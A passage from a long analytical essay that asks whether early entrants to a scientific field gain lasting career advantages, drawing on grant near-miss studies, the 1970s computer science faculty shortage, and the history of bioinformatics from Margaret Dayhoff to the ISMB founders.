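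These are averages. Within individual pairs, the researcher with the top co-author ended up with more citations only 56 to 61 percent of the time, depending on the discipline. After adjusting for early record and institution, Li and colleagues estimated that a top co-author raised the odds of becoming a top scientist by 14 to 19 percent. For someone who would otherwise have a 15.7 percent chance, that means a chance of about 18 percent rather than 27 percent.

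Even this estimate may be too high. Having a famous co-author is less a matter of chance than landing just above a grant cut-off. Li and colleagues acknowledge that top scientists may attract the best students and that their analysis could not adjust for this. A supervisor can notice ability long before it shows in citations. Everyone in the sample had also stayed in research for twenty years, so the comparison cannot show whether a famous co-author helps people stay.

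Collaboration may also be more a result of success than a cause of it. In *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,876 Brazilian researchers who held a competitive national fellowship. On average, a researcher with 1 percent more papers had 1.3 percent more co-authors. The number of papers predicted the spread of co-author numbers well, but the number of co-authors predicted the spread of paper numbers badly. The team took this as a sign that productive scientists attract collaborators. This is weak evidence about cause, because career totals don't show whether the papers or the co-authors came first. The results were also inconclusive outside the laboratory sciences and engineering. The study didn't measure how eminent the co-authors were, so one famous collaborator might still matter.

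### Inequality within a career cohort

Allison and Stewart (1974), in *Productivity Differences Among Scientists*, proposed a test for cumulative advantage. If each success makes the next one more likely, output should become more unequal over time among scientists who began their careers together.

A widening gap in papers is not enough to pass this test. Researchers usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 1 (one person has everything). It depends on shares, so it stays the same if one scientist always publishes three times as much as another, even though the gap in papers between them grows. It rises only if those ahead speed up relative to the others.

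Allison and Stewart found rising inequality among chemists, physicists and mathematicians, but their survey was taken at one time, so they had to compare older scientists with younger ones who had begun their careers under different conditions. Allison, Long and Krauze (1982), in *Cumulative Advantage and Inequality in Science*, instead followed cohorts of biochemists and chemists over time. Inequality in publications again rose, but inequality in citations to all of a scientist's earlier work did not. The citation result is a problem for the theory of cumulative advantage, since citations measure recognition more closely than publications do.

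Frota and colleagues applied the test to their Brazilian researchers. The Gini coefficient for publications was about 0.4 and rose steadily, by 0.019 per decade after the doctorate. The coefficient for co-authors was higher, at about 0.6, but it fell between ten and twenty years after the doctorate, rose over the next ten years, and then levelled off. Advantage therefore seems to accumulate more in output than in number of co-authors. This pattern was clear in engineering but reversed in the applied social sciences.

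Publication inequality rises by only about 0.06 over thirty years, perhaps partly because everyone in the sample had won the fellowship. The sample therefore leaves out people whose careers stalled early, whom cumulative advantage should have left furthest behind. Like Allison and Stewart, Frota and colleagues compared people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people over time.

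Inequality is much greater among scientists who publish in the most selective journals. Petersen and Penner (2014), in *Inequality and cumulative advantage in science careers*, grouped authors by when they first published in *Nature*, *Science* or *PNAS*. Among those who started in the 1970s, the top 1 percent held 22 percent of the citations, after adjusting for the age of the papers. The average wait between papers in these journals fell from 3.6 years between the first and second to about one year by the sixteenth. Some of this fall is a selection effect, because only people who publish quickly reach a sixteenth paper.

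A scientist's later papers in these journals also tended to draw fewer citations than the earlier ones, relative to other papers of the same year. Petersen and Penner suggest that editors and reviewers may become too favourable to authors they already know. An exceptional success may also be hard to repeat, particularly if it got the author into the sample.

Rising inequality is an uncertain sign of cumulative advantage, because output would also become more unequal if less productive scientists moved into teaching or administration, or if some people's abilities took longer to develop. Cumulative advantage can also occur without making shares more unequal, as with the two bank accounts that earn the same rate of interest. The near-miss comparisons are better evidence because they do not depend on how inequality changes with age.

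### How much early recognition is worth

Early recognition probably causes some later success, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. Winning an early grant raised the chance of winning another by 16 percentage points in the Netherlands and by about 2 points in a replication. The replication is larger and covers more funders, so it is the better guide to a typical grant. The Dutch result shows how large the effect can be when one scheme dominates a country's funding and counts earlier grants in an applicant's favour.

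Even the Dutch effect did not determine most careers. By 2018, 28 percent of the narrow winners had become full professors, compared with 19 percent of the narrow losers. Bol and colleagues calculated that the €180,000 gap at the cut-off equaled 40 percent of the difference in later funding between the best and worst applicants. The remaining 60 percent could reflect ability, or advantages that people already had when they applied.

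Researchers compete for funding many times in a career, and small effects could add up if each win made the next more likely. The effects could also fade, since the NIH losers who stayed had caught up in funding within ten years. The strongest evidence is that people who lost early were less likely to compete again, which was found in the Netherlands, at the NIH and in the replication.

None of these studies compares people who entered a field early with people who entered it late. Their winners and losers competed for the same grants at similar stages of their careers, mostly in established subjects. Early entrants could benefit from the same processes if being early made a first success more likely, perhaps because fewer people were competing for it. But a very young field may have no grants or prizes of its own, in which case a newcomer's first recognition is more likely to be a job.

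## Early computer science: more posts than people to fill them

A new field can create jobs faster than it trains people to do them. Early entrants then rise because posts are empty, and they help decide who comes after them (the vacancy mechanism). When American universities opened the first computer science departments in the 1960s, almost nobody held a doctorate in the subject, so many of the posts went to mathematicians, engineers and people from industry. These recruits designed the first courses, hired their colleagues and trained students who could fill the next round of posts.

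The United States had about a dozen computer science departments or programmes at the end of 1965. According to Peter Denning's letter *Eating Our Seed Corn* (1981), it had 60 that granted doctorates ten years later, so the number had doubled roughly every four years. Early departments here are those that opened before 1966, and early entrants are people who joined a department before 1970.

### How empty posts help the people already there

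Suppose a field has 100 professors, who each stay for 30 years and train one new PhD every three years. About 33 people finish a doctorate each year. If 40 percent of them want a university job, there are 13 candidates. About three professors retire each year, and if universities also add 15 percent more posts, they have 18 to fill. Every candidate gets a job and five posts stay empty. If the universities then stop expanding, 13 candidates a year compete for three posts. Each candidate's chance of getting one falls from near certainty to less than one in four, although the candidates are just as able as before.

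The advantage in this example comes from growth in the number of posts, which may not coincide with the field's first years. That growth can also end abruptly, and because a doctorate takes five years or more, students who begin while jobs are plentiful may finish after it has stopped.

Senior posts are different because a new department needs a head at once but may not need another for a long time. After the first appointments, anyone who wants to run a department has to wait for a head to leave or for another university to open a department.

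### Who the first heads were

Purdue University opened the first American computer science department in October 1962. Rice and Rosen, in *History of the Department*, name five people who taught there in the first year, some of them part-time. Its head, Samuel Conte, came from the aerospace company TRW. His obituary, *Computer science pioneer Samuel D. Conte dies at 85*, implies that he was about 45 at the time. The department grew to ten regular faculty in 1968 and twenty in 1972, but it awarded its first two doctorates only in 1966, according to Purdue University's *Milestones and Principal Events from 1962-1996*, so it could not have trained most of its own staff.

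Orrin Taulbee left Goodyear Aerospace in 1966 to head the new computer science department at the University of Pittsburgh. According to the university's history of the department, people with computer science doctorates "were not to be found". Taulbee also ran the university's computer centre until other departments complained that the computer scientists were getting special access to it.

Fred Brooks, who founded the computer science department at the University of North Carolina, taught six courses in 1965–66 while recruiting staff and supervising theses. The first senior people to join him held joint appointments with English and sociology, which let the department broaden faster than its budget grew, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *Growth of a Department*.

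Jack Minker became the first permanent chair of computer science at the University of Maryland in 1974. He was an early entrant who had arrived as a visitor in 1967, and by then he had already chosen the programme committee for a national computing conference. Conte, Taulbee and Minker were all established before they took charge, so early entrants to computer science were not necessarily young. It is also hard to credit their later influence to timing alone, because a university that wanted a head in 1962 presumably picked someone who had already shown he could run things.

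Younger people benefited too. Minker recruited Chuck Rieger to the University of Maryland in 1973, while Rieger was still finishing a dissertation at Stanford. Rieger, who wrote the foreword to Minker's *Beginning of Computing and Computer Science at the University of Maryland* (2004), started as an assistant professor the next spring and was completely free to choose research topics. This case fits the idea that early entrants get independence sooner, but these histories do not compare how quickly early and later recruits were promoted. They also cover only departments that survived, and people who had helped build those departments wrote several of them.

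The founders also helped settle, beyond their own universities, what students should learn and which departments belonged to the field. William Atchison, who ran Maryland's computer science centre, chaired the committee that wrote *Curriculum '68*, and Conte was a member. The model undergraduate degree it set out closely resembled Purdue's. Conte and Taulbee also ran the annual survey of the field's doctorates and jobs. It covered only PhD-granting departments with "computer science" in their names, so it left out computer engineering departments and computing groups inside mathematics departments.

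Conte headed his department for 17 years and Taulbee his for 18. Someone who joined either department in the late 1960s had little prospect of running it soon, but headships kept opening elsewhere, and later entrants to the field could still found departments of their own. The number of American departments granting doctorates rose from 60 in 1975 to 77 in 1980, and the National Academies' *Computing the Future* put it at over 150 about ten years later.

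### The faculty shortage

Rice and Rosen recall that almost every computer science department had unfilled posts throughout the 1970s. The most quoted figures come from *A Discipline in Crisis*, the report of a 1980 meeting of department heads, which appears at length in Stanford's *What happened during the downturn in the 1980s?*. American and Canadian universities produced 248 computer science PhDs in 1979. Fewer than 100 of them chose academic careers, while more than 650 academic posts were open.

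That is nearly seven posts for each new candidate, but the ratio overstates the shortage at research universities. Denning's letter reports that 53 departments averaged 3.6 open posts in 1979–80 and filled 2.5 of them, or about 70 percent. At 3.6 posts each, the 83 departments that granted doctorates in the two countries would have had only about 300 openings. Many of the other posts were presumably at colleges without doctoral programmes. Departments could also hire from each other, though each such hire left a vacancy elsewhere.

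The shortage was still severe. American computer science departments had 805 faculty with PhDs in 1975 and 837 in 1979, an increase of 4 percent, while student demand grew by 15 to 20 percent a year, or at least 75 percent over the same period. Purdue's administration offered its department more posts, which Rice and Rosen describe as "completely safe" because the department could not fill the ones it had. Wellesley College made six offers in 1982–83 before anyone accepted.

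Universities had brought in people from other fields in the 1960s, but later found this hard to do. Curtis, in *Computer Manpower*, a report for the National Science Foundation, compared them with companies, which were hiring people from every discipline and retraining them on the job. Universities insisted on PhDs, and few people had one in computing. A workshop in 1982 concluded that a mathematician would need two summers and the year between them to train as an adequate teacher of undergraduate computing, and would still not be a computer scientist. Nearly 400 academics from other subjects went back to university in the summer of 1984 to learn to teach computing. They took most of the posts at less prestigious universities and liberal arts colleges, while people with formal training in computing remained dominant at research universities. Latecomers could therefore still find posts, but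 mostly at institutions with less influence over research.

Getting a post easily did not guarantee a good research career. In the survey of engineering schools that Curtis cites, 80 percent of universities had responded to rising student numbers by increasing teaching loads, and 35 percent reported fewer research opportunities for faculty. At Pittsburgh, the number of full-time faculty stayed about the same from 1976 to 1985, while the department's teaching grew fivefold over roughly the same decade. According to the department's history, this left too little time for research. Heavy teaching also drove people into industry, which made the shortage worse.

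The supply of new PhDs did eventually grow, from 256 in 1984 to 625 in 1989, according to the survey that Conte and Taulbee had started. *Computing the Future* reports that new PhDs were by then complaining of a tight academic market, although some observers thought that only the top research universities were short of openings. Of the new PhDs of 1989, 43 percent planned to go straight into a permanent academic post, compared with 12 percent in the biological sciences and 8 percent in physics and astronomy. The figure for mathematics was 49 percent, so the high share in computer science is not clear evidence of a lasting benefit from the shortage. Part of the gap probably exists because new PhDs in laboratory sciences customarily spend several years in temporary research posts first.

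That custom later spread in computing. Way, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks*, studied 2,659 professors at North American universities. Among those who started their first assistant professorship before 2002, 15.5 percent had spent extra years preparing in a temporary research post, compared with 28.1 percent of those who started later.

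Shortages returned long after the field had stopped being new. Zweben (1999), in *Seed Corn at the Millennium*, described reports of unfilled posts and aggressive recruitment by industry, though he judged the evidence of a new crisis weak. Stanford's *Resources for the CS Capacity Crisis* describes another shortage in the late 2010s, with about five open posts for each candidate. These shortages coincided with surges in student numbers. Someone hoping to benefit from unfilled posts may therefore do better to look for rapidly growing demand than for a new field.

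### Which early departments still lead

The first computer science departments might be expected to lead the field today if they trained the people who staffed later ones. In *Who Earned First Computer Science Ph.D.?*, London identified twelve American computer science departments or programmes that existed by the end of 1965. By his dates, only three had awarded a computer science doctorate by then: the University of Wisconsin and Washington University in St. Louis in June 1965, and the University of Pennsylvania in December.

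London counted only degrees with "computer science" in the name of the subject or department. This rule excluded his own doctorate, earned in June 1964 through a computing programme at what is now Carnegie Mellon, because the degree was formally in mathematics. It also excluded degrees from Princeton's Digital Systems programme and North Carolina's Information Sciences department.

The modern figures below come from *computer science open data*, which compiles records on about 5,000 computer science professors in the United States and Canada as of April 2022. It lists the 25 universities that trained the most of these professors.

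| University | Department or programme opened | Professors trained | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 1959 | 80 | 17th |
| Purdue | 1962 | 82 | 16th |
| Wisconsin | 1964 | 85 | joint 14th |
| Michigan | 1964 | 73 | 18th |
| Illinois | 1964 | 202 | 5th |
| Virginia | 1964 | 48 or fewer | below 25th |
| Stanford | 1965 | 257 | 4th |
| Carnegie Mellon | 1965 | 318 | 2nd |
| Cornell | 1965 | 132 | 6th |
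| Iowa | 1965 | 48 or fewer | below 25th |
| Utah | 1965 | 48 or fewer | below 25th |
| Washington University | 1965 | 48 or fewer | below 25th |

Eight of the twelve are in the top 25, and four are in the top ten. The eight trained about a quarter of all the professors. Only 17 of the roughly 190 other doctorate-granting departments in North America made the top 25, so an early department was about seven times as likely as a later one to become a major source of professors.

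The three universities that awarded the first doctorates did less well. Wisconsin and Pennsylvania together trained 165 of the professors, and Washington University is outside the top 25. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which is not on London's list, trained 410.

The opening date also does not explain the differences among the twelve. Of the six that opened in 1965, three are now in the top six and three are outside the top 25. Purdue opened more than two years before Stanford, but Stanford has trained three times as many professors.

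### Opening date or university prestige?

Researchers study these patterns with faculty hiring networks, which map where professors earned their doctorates and where they now work. Netzschleuder's *faculty_hiring* (2021) describes one that Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore compiled by hand, covering 205 computer science departments as well as business schools and history departments. The blog post *hierarchies in faculty hiring networks* (2015) quotes their finding that, in each discipline, a quarter of the institutions had trained 71 to 86 percent of the faculty.

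The same data can be used to rank universities by prestige. The ranking is the order in which the fewest people hold a job at a university ranked above the one that trained them. In computing, Way and colleagues found that only 12 percent had moved up in this way. They also found that both a candidate's number of publications and the prestige of the university that trained them affected hiring.

A reader of the blog post pointed out that a department whose graduates all go to work at Google could top the ranking, because it has no graduates in academic posts to count against it. Simple counts, like those in the table, avoid this problem but favour large departments. *computer science open data* also ranks universities by a method that gives more credit for placing graduates at universities whose own graduates are in demand. The same eight early departments all rank in the top 21 on that measure.

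Prestige appears to belong to whole universities as much as to particular departments. In *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention*, Wapman, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined 295,089 American faculty in 107 fields. For nearly half of all pairs of fields, universities' ranks in the two fields had a correlation above 0.7. Ranks in computing and mathematics were especially closely correlated with those in engineering and the humanities. An early start in computing could hardly have raised a university's standing in the humanities, so the likelier cause is something the whole university shares, such as money or reputation.

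Universities that opened no computer science department before 1966 provide another test. The five universities that trained the most American professors across all fields are Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin and Stanford. All five are in the top 25 for computing, although Harvard and third-ranked Berkeley are missing from London's list.

However, a university could start early in computing without a computer science department. MIT and Berkeley taught computing within electrical engineering, and Curtis notes that official statistics therefore left them out of computer science. Minker, drawing on the historian William Aspray, names five universities that led academic computing in the 1940s: MIT, Harvard, Pennsylvania, Columbia and Princeton. All five are in the modern top 25, but only Pennsylvania is among London's twelve. Maryland opened its department in 1973 and is now 12th, ahead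 of Purdue and Wisconsin, but its computer science centre had done research and teaching since 1962. An early start in computing research may therefore have mattered more than an early department. But most of these universities were also prestigious, and they could afford computers when few others could.

Prestige does not explain every case. Carnegie Mellon and Illinois are second and fifth in computing but are not among the five leading universities across all fields. Illinois had a strong computing programme in the 1950s, and Carnegie Mellon started its interdisciplinary one in 1961. Carnegie Mellon now has a school of computer science with seven departments, which fits Merton's suggestion that a university unable to lead in every field might concentrate its money on a few. Washington University is an exception in the other direction. It is a wealthy private university and awarded one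 of the first two doctorates in computer science, but it did not become a major source of professors.

On balance, a university's prestige explains its department's modern ranking better than the department's opening date does. The evidence is limited, since there are only twelve early departments and the prestige figures are recent. Success in computing may also have raised a university's general reputation, and Stanford is an obvious candidate. None of these comparisons accounts for the universities' wealth in the 1960s, so they cannot separate the effect of money from that of reputation.

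Once a ranking exists, hiring tends to preserve it. The simulations in *The Dynamics of Faculty Hiring Networks* (2021) produced steep hierarchies even when prestige had only a modest influence on hiring, and the paper concludes that such rankings are unlikely to change within one person's career. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) found that faculty at prestigious departments were also the most central in the network of computer scientists who write papers together.

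A single department can still fall much faster than that. Purdue ranked in the top ten through the 1970s but, according to Stanford's account, dropped significantly after the crises of the 1980s, when student numbers overwhelmed its staff and space. Conte had stepped down by then, after 17 years as head, so his early start had already given him a long period of influence.

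## Bioinformatics: an early shortage, and pioneers who came too soon

Bioinformatics is the use of computers to store, compare and interpret biological data, particularly the sequences of building blocks in proteins and DNA. Some people use the name only for the software and call the science computational biology, but Searls (2010), in *The Roots of Bioinformatics*, treats them as one field because they overlap so much.

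Bioinformatics had two early periods. *The origins of bioinformatics* (2000) describes how a few researchers started using computers to analyse protein sequences in the early 1960s, about a decade before DNA sequencing became feasible. The field began to grow rapidly only with the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all of human DNA, which started in 1990. Here, early entrants to the first period are people who joined before 1970, and early entrants to the second are those who had joined by the end of 1991. The first group waited about thirty years for demand for their skills, which the second group found almost immediately.

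### Margaret Dayhoff

Margaret Dayhoff led much of the early work. She earned a doctorate in quantum chemistry from Columbia University in 1948, using punched-card machines for her calculations, then held junior research posts and spent some years raising her children. When she applied for her own funding in the early 1960s, the NIH turned her down, saying, according to Smithsonian Magazine, that she had been "out of really intimate touch for some time" with a fast-moving subject. In 1960 she joined the National Biomedical Research Foundation, a private institution near Washington that Robert Ledley, a dentist who had retrained in physics, had just founded to bring computers into biology and medicine.

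Biochemists at the time worked out a protein's sequence by cutting it into overlapping pieces, reading each piece, and fitting the pieces back together by hand. Dayhoff and Ledley wrote programs that could do the fitting in less than five minutes. Strasser found in *Collecting, Comparing, and Computing Sequences* (2010) that hardly anyone else cited their papers on these programs in the 1960s or 1970s. Many biochemists had no computer or could not program one, and some disliked the idea of using one. Dayhoff and Ledley gained no first-mover advantage in citations, because for years there were hardly any later authors to cite them.

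In 1965 Dayhoff, Richard Eck and two colleagues published the *Atlas of Protein Sequence and Structure*, the first computerised collection of protein sequences, which covered about 70 proteins. They sent it to more than 70 scientists, who were mostly enthusiastic but tended to see it as a compilation of other people's results. When Dayhoff asked about joining the American Society of Biological Chemists in 1969, one biochemist replied that members had to have done research of their own, and that the *Atlas* "scarcely fits into this pattern". Another discouraged her because she did no experiments.

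The *Atlas* did contain original research. The 1966 edition included an evolutionary tree of species from yeast to humans, which Dayhoff and Eck had built by computer from the sequences of one protein. Walter Fitch and Emanuel Margoliash published a tree with the same branches a year later, and people often wrongly credit them with the first tree of its kind.

Dayhoff did eventually gain recognition. She became a professor at Georgetown University and, in her mid-fifties, president of the Biophysical Society. Researchers widely adopted her method of estimating how readily one protein building block replaces another during evolution. But her funding remained insecure. In 1981, after the NIH had rejected a funding request for the *Atlas*, she complained that "databases do not inspire excitement". The *Atlas* served as a model for GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences founded the following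 year, but Los Alamos National Laboratory ran GenBank. Dayhoff died of a heart attack in 1983, at 57, according to CSHL WiSE, and the Biophysical Society later named an award after her.

She had other difficulties besides timing. Strasser thinks her being a woman probably affected how people valued the *Atlas*, and almost everyone who worked on it was a woman. The team also copyrighted the *Atlas*, which made some users uncomfortable, and declined to settle who had discovered a sequence first, so biochemists got no credit for sending in unpublished work. However, a paper that Ledley published alone in 1955, on using computers to crack the genetic code, also went almost uncited. It had produced no results, but its reception suggests that biologists were slow to take an interest in computing, regardless of who proposed it.

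### The founders of ISMB

By the late 1980s, the NIH and the Department of Energy were competing for control of the Human Genome Project, and the NIH needed to show that it had computing skills. In March 1989 its National Library of Medicine hired Lawrence Hunter, who had just finished a doctorate in artificial intelligence at Yale. He had been writing programs to diagnose lung tumours and wanted a job that would not make him miserable. *The Roots of Bioinformatics in ISMB* (Gibson, 2012), a history based on interviews with the founders, describes him as one of the first computer scientists the library hired as a staff scientist.

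Hunter kept a database of AI researchers interested in molecular biology. In November 1991 he used it to invite people to a two-day workshop, which 36 attended. They decided they needed a journal, a conference, a summer school and a scientific society because, as Hunter put it, "That's what a 'real field' has". The conference, Intelligent Systems for Molecular Biology (ISMB), first met in 1993. David Searls, one of its three chairs, registered people at a table in the hotel lobby.

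The first ISMB accepted 52 of 69 submitted papers, or 75 percent. In 2004, more than 2,000 people attended, and the conference accepted 67 of 492 papers, or 14 percent. Early entrants therefore found it much easier to get a paper accepted, although a 2004 paper probably did more for its author's reputation.

Gibson interviewed eight of the early organisers and reported what they were doing in 2012.

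| Organiser | First ISMB organised | Position in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Hunter | 1993 | Professor, University of Colorado |
| David Searls | 1993 | Independent; formerly senior vice president, GlaxoSmithKline |
| Jude Shavlik | 1993 | Professor, University of Wisconsin |
| Russ Altman | 1994 | Professor, Stanford University |
| Peter Karp | 1994 | Director of a bioinformatics group, SRI International |
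| Richard Lathrop | 1994 | Professor, University of California, Irvine |
| Chris Rawlings | 1995 | Head of department, Rothamsted Research |
| Alfonso Valencia | 1997 | Director, Spanish National Bioinformatics Institute |

Philip Bourne, who co-chaired the conference in 2000, later became the NIH's associate director for data science and then the founding dean of the University of Virginia's school of data science.

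All of them did well, but Gibson chose people who had been prominent in the conference's history, so survivorship bias is likely. They might also have done well elsewhere; Hunter, for example, could have gone into computer animation, where film studios badly wanted people with his training. Entering bioinformatics early may have affected their choice of field more than their chances of becoming leaders.

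The 36 people at the workshop make a fairer sample, because Hunter invited them before anyone knew whether the field would grow. Gibson does not follow most of their careers, but his lists show that within a few years they lost control of the conference they had planned. Five of the seven people who chaired it from 1993 to 1996 had been at the workshop, compared with only three of the 22 non-honorary chairs he names from 1997 to 2012. Some of the later chairs may also have been early entrants, since the workshop was mainly for AI researchers and other people had already been using computers to study protein structure and evolution.

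### The shortage of the 1990s

In *Bioinformatics*, the economists Stephan and Black counted 209 bioinformatics positions advertised in the journal *Science* in 1996 and 354 in 1997. About 63 percent of the advertisers were companies. The drug company SmithKline Beecham announced in 1996 that it planned to double its bioinformatics staff of 30, and it later advertised plans to double a staff of 40. It also recruited established researchers, including Searls from the University of Pennsylvania and Rawlings from the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London.

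Very few people had trained for these jobs. In a survey covering roughly the year to March 1999, training programmes reported that 53 of their students and postdoctoral researchers had taken jobs. Nearly seven positions had been advertised in 1997 for each person placed, about the same ratio as in computer science in 1979. The bioinformatics ratio is rough because the advertisements and placements come from different years, only 16 of the 21 known programmes supplied data, and many of the advertisements asked for experienced people. Stephan and Black concluded that most of the jobs either stayed empty or went to people from other fields. For example, the head of computational biology at the drug company Merck was a physicist.

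Pay was high. Of the eight new PhDs whose salaries the programmes reported, seven earned more than $70,000. In 1995, the median for new PhDs was $30,000 in the biological and health sciences and $54,000 in computer science. The gap with biology arose partly because most new biologists were in low-paid temporary research posts.

Universities were nonetheless slow to train more people. In 1999 the United States had nine doctoral programmes in computational biology and about 194 in biochemistry and molecular biology. Stephan and Black think the main problem was that life science professors follow grant money rather than the job market, because they depend on research grants to run their laboratories. The NIH was supporting more than 25,000 research grants a year, but only 107 of its individual grants listed computational biology among their keywords. Funders put most of their money for the field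 into training programmes, which needed a whole department to cooperate, rather than into research grants, which would have rewarded individual professors.

Departments also had little reason to worry about what companies wanted, because they had plenty of applicants and could place their graduates in temporary research posts. A bioinformatics programme usually had to involve several departments, often in different colleges. These departments would have to agree on who got the new posts and who decided on promotions.

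Retraining people from neighbouring fields was no easier. Computer scientists already earned good salaries and had little reason to study biology. Plenty of biologists wanted to switch, but few knew enough mathematics. When the University of Pennsylvania advertised two postdoctoral training places, more than 200 people applied, but fewer than five were qualified. Entering bioinformatics early therefore mainly benefited people who already had an unusual combination of skills, and the high salaries were partly a reward for those skills rather than for timing.

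Early entrants to bioinformatics mostly filled vacancies in companies, not in universities as in early computer science. Of the 42 people in the survey whose employers Stephan and Black could identify, 34 went to the private sector and seven to academic institutions. Recruitment by companies also made training harder. Pennsylvania's programme survived Searls's departure, but the remaining staff were stretched, and Baylor College of Medicine reportedly had difficulties after SmithKline hired away one of its professors.

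### When training caught up

The shortage lasted only a few years. In a later study, also called *Bioinformatics*, Black and Stephan (2004) found that the number of institutions offering training had grown from 21 in 1999 to 74 in 2003. Enrolment had risen from 169 to 881, and the true figure was higher because 30 institutions did not reply. *Science* carried fewer advertisements for bioinformatics jobs in 2003 than in 1997, and the extra pay had almost disappeared. According to Metro Silicon Valley, there had been more than 170 bioinformatics companies by 2002, but many then closed.

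A student who saw the 1997 advertisements and spent five years on a doctorate would have finished in 2002, in the middle of this slump. Students may not have realised how much had changed, because articles and university websites were still repeating a forecast that the United States would have 20,000 bioinformatics jobs to fill by 2005.

Prospects were better in universities, which needed staff for their new programmes and had become the strongest source of demand. These posts were mainly for people with doctorates, although master's programmes had grown fastest in number. Many of the remaining company jobs required considerable experience. Both changes favoured people who had entered the field before the boom in training. University posts like those computer scientists had found in their field's first decade thus became available in bioinformatics about ten years after the ISMB workshop.

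Training has continued to expand. American universities awarded 1,336 bioinformatics degrees in 2024, according to Data USA's *Bioinformatics*.

### Credit and service work

Even bioinformaticians with academic jobs have often struggled to get credit. For *Generations of interdisciplinarity in bioinformatics* (2016), Bartlett, Lewis and Williams surveyed 326 researchers in British universities in 2010 and 2011, and drew on about ten years of interviews. They describe a field that has become central to biology while its members remain marginal in their universities. Universities and funders assess research by discipline, and bioinformatics often counts as neither good biology nor good computer science. Many bioinformaticians expected to be treated as research scientists, but biologists treated them as a support service. Dayhoff had met much the same attitude forty years earlier.

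One respondent thought that "very special people" start a field and then leave, and that ordinary people take over once universities begin to teach it. If so, the success of early entrants would be largely a selection effect. Bartlett and colleagues disagree, arguing that established careers and methods can attract good people too. The survey cannot settle this because its participants chose whether to respond and included no one who had left the field.

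Some leading bioinformaticians have questioned whether the field will remain separate. Lincoln Stein, who entered it in 1992 through a summer job during his medical training, predicted in 2003 that it would no longer be a separate discipline in ten years (recalled in Stein, 2008). The number of degrees awarded since suggests that he was at least too hasty. Bourne (2021), in *Is "bioinformatics" dead?*, considers the field very much alive but thinks its name no longer fits what people in it do.

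Ouzounis (2026), who chaired ISMB in 1997, goes further in *The total eclipse of bioinformatics*. He argues that computation is now part of nearly all biology, and that perhaps fewer people call themselves bioinformaticians as a result. He welcomes this but warns that funders, especially in Europe, are treating bioinformatics as infrastructure and cutting the money for original research. These are the opinions of people who helped build the field and care about its standing, not measurements of how bioinformaticians' careers have changed.

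### When early entry paid

The clearest difference between Dayhoff and the ISMB founders is how long they had to wait for demand. Dayhoff was 35 when she joined Ledley's foundation. Had she lived, she would have been 65 when the Human Genome Project began and 72 when *Science* carried those 354 advertisements. Hunter finished his doctorate in 1988 and was chairing the field's new conference five years later. He happened to be looking for work when the NIH needed a computer scientist, and had foreseen the boom no better than she had. Entering a field too early can be as damaging as entering too late, and is harder to recognise at the time.

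The later group also had institutions that could reward their kind of work. Dayhoff had to seek recognition from biochemists, who valued experiments, whereas the ISMB founders set up their own conference and had people in the field choose the papers. Karp recalls that biology conferences mostly invited their speakers, while ISMB reviewed submissions, as computer science conferences did, to give everyone a chance. The founders' careers also depended on companies and universities that wanted to hire people like them.

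Employers saw bioinformatics as a distinct skill, at least for a while, and this probably helped early entrants, since companies would hardly have paid so much extra for something most biologists could do. But early entrants did not need separate bioinformatics departments. By 2012 Hunter was a professor of pharmacology and computer science, and Altman of bioengineering, genetics and medicine. Both had established themselves before computing became routine in biology.

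Later entrants had to do something harder to earn the same standing as early ones. Altman considers applying existing software a service, but says inventing new methods makes the bioinformatician an equal colleague. In the early 1990s, someone had to write most of the software before anyone could apply it. As good tools became widely available, more of the work could consist of running them.

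## Telling lucky timing from ability

There are four possible explanations for why early entrants, such as the founders of the ISMB conference, hold many of a field's leading posts. Being early may have helped them, for example because they faced less competition for jobs. More able or committed people may have joined early (a selection effect). Early entrants have also had more years to collect citations and win promotion. Finally, people may remember only the early entrants who succeeded (survivorship bias).

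Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they imply different things for a newcomer. If early entrants lead only because they have had more years, a newcomer to any field can get the same rewards in time. Joining a young field should benefit someone of ordinary ability only if entering early is itself an advantage.

### An invented example

Suppose a field has 20 leading posts, and early entrants hold 10 of them and late entrants the other 10. A researcher counts 50 early entrants in the field and 1,000 late ones. An early entrant's chance of holding a leading post appears to be 20 percent, and a late entrant's 1 percent.

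However, the field started keeping membership records only when it began to grow. The 1,000 late entrants include everyone who joined, but the 50 early entrants include only those who had stayed. Another 150 joined early and left, perhaps because nobody could pay them. Including them lowers the early entrants' success rate to 5 percent.

Most of the late entrants have also had little time to reach a leading post. All the early entrants joined at least ten years ago, but only 200 of the late ones did. Eight of those 200 hold a leading post, a success rate of 4 percent.

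| Comparison | Early entrants | Late entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Early entrants who stayed, all late entrants | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Adding the early entrants who left | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Only people who joined at least ten years ago | 10 of 200 (5%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |

A twentyfold advantage has shrunk to one percentage point, which could easily be chance but could also be a selection effect. Suppose exceptional researchers have a 21 percent chance of a leading post regardless of when they join, and everyone else has a 1 percent chance. If 40 of the 200 early entrants and 30 of the 200 late ones were exceptional, the two groups would hold 10 and 8 posts on average, or 5 and 4 percent. This small difference in who joined would explain the whole gap and be hard to detect afterwards.

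Some of the 150 people who left may have done well elsewhere. But if they left because the young field had no jobs for them, an estimate that omits them makes early entry look safer than it was.

Comparisons of real academic generations have the same problem. Rauber and Ursprung point out that older cohorts consist of people who survived in academia, so their members were probably more productive on average.

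Better records can correct for missing people and unequal years, but as Gelastopoulos and colleagues' proof implies, they cannot show whether abler people entered early. Stronger evidence comes from events that gave some people better timing regardless of ability. Near-miss studies similarly use the luck of landing just above a grant cut-off.

### Economists in good and bad years

Students have little control over the state of the economy when they graduate. In a review of research on workers in general, von Wachter (2020) writes that starting a career in a recession can affect people for many years, sometimes well into middle age.

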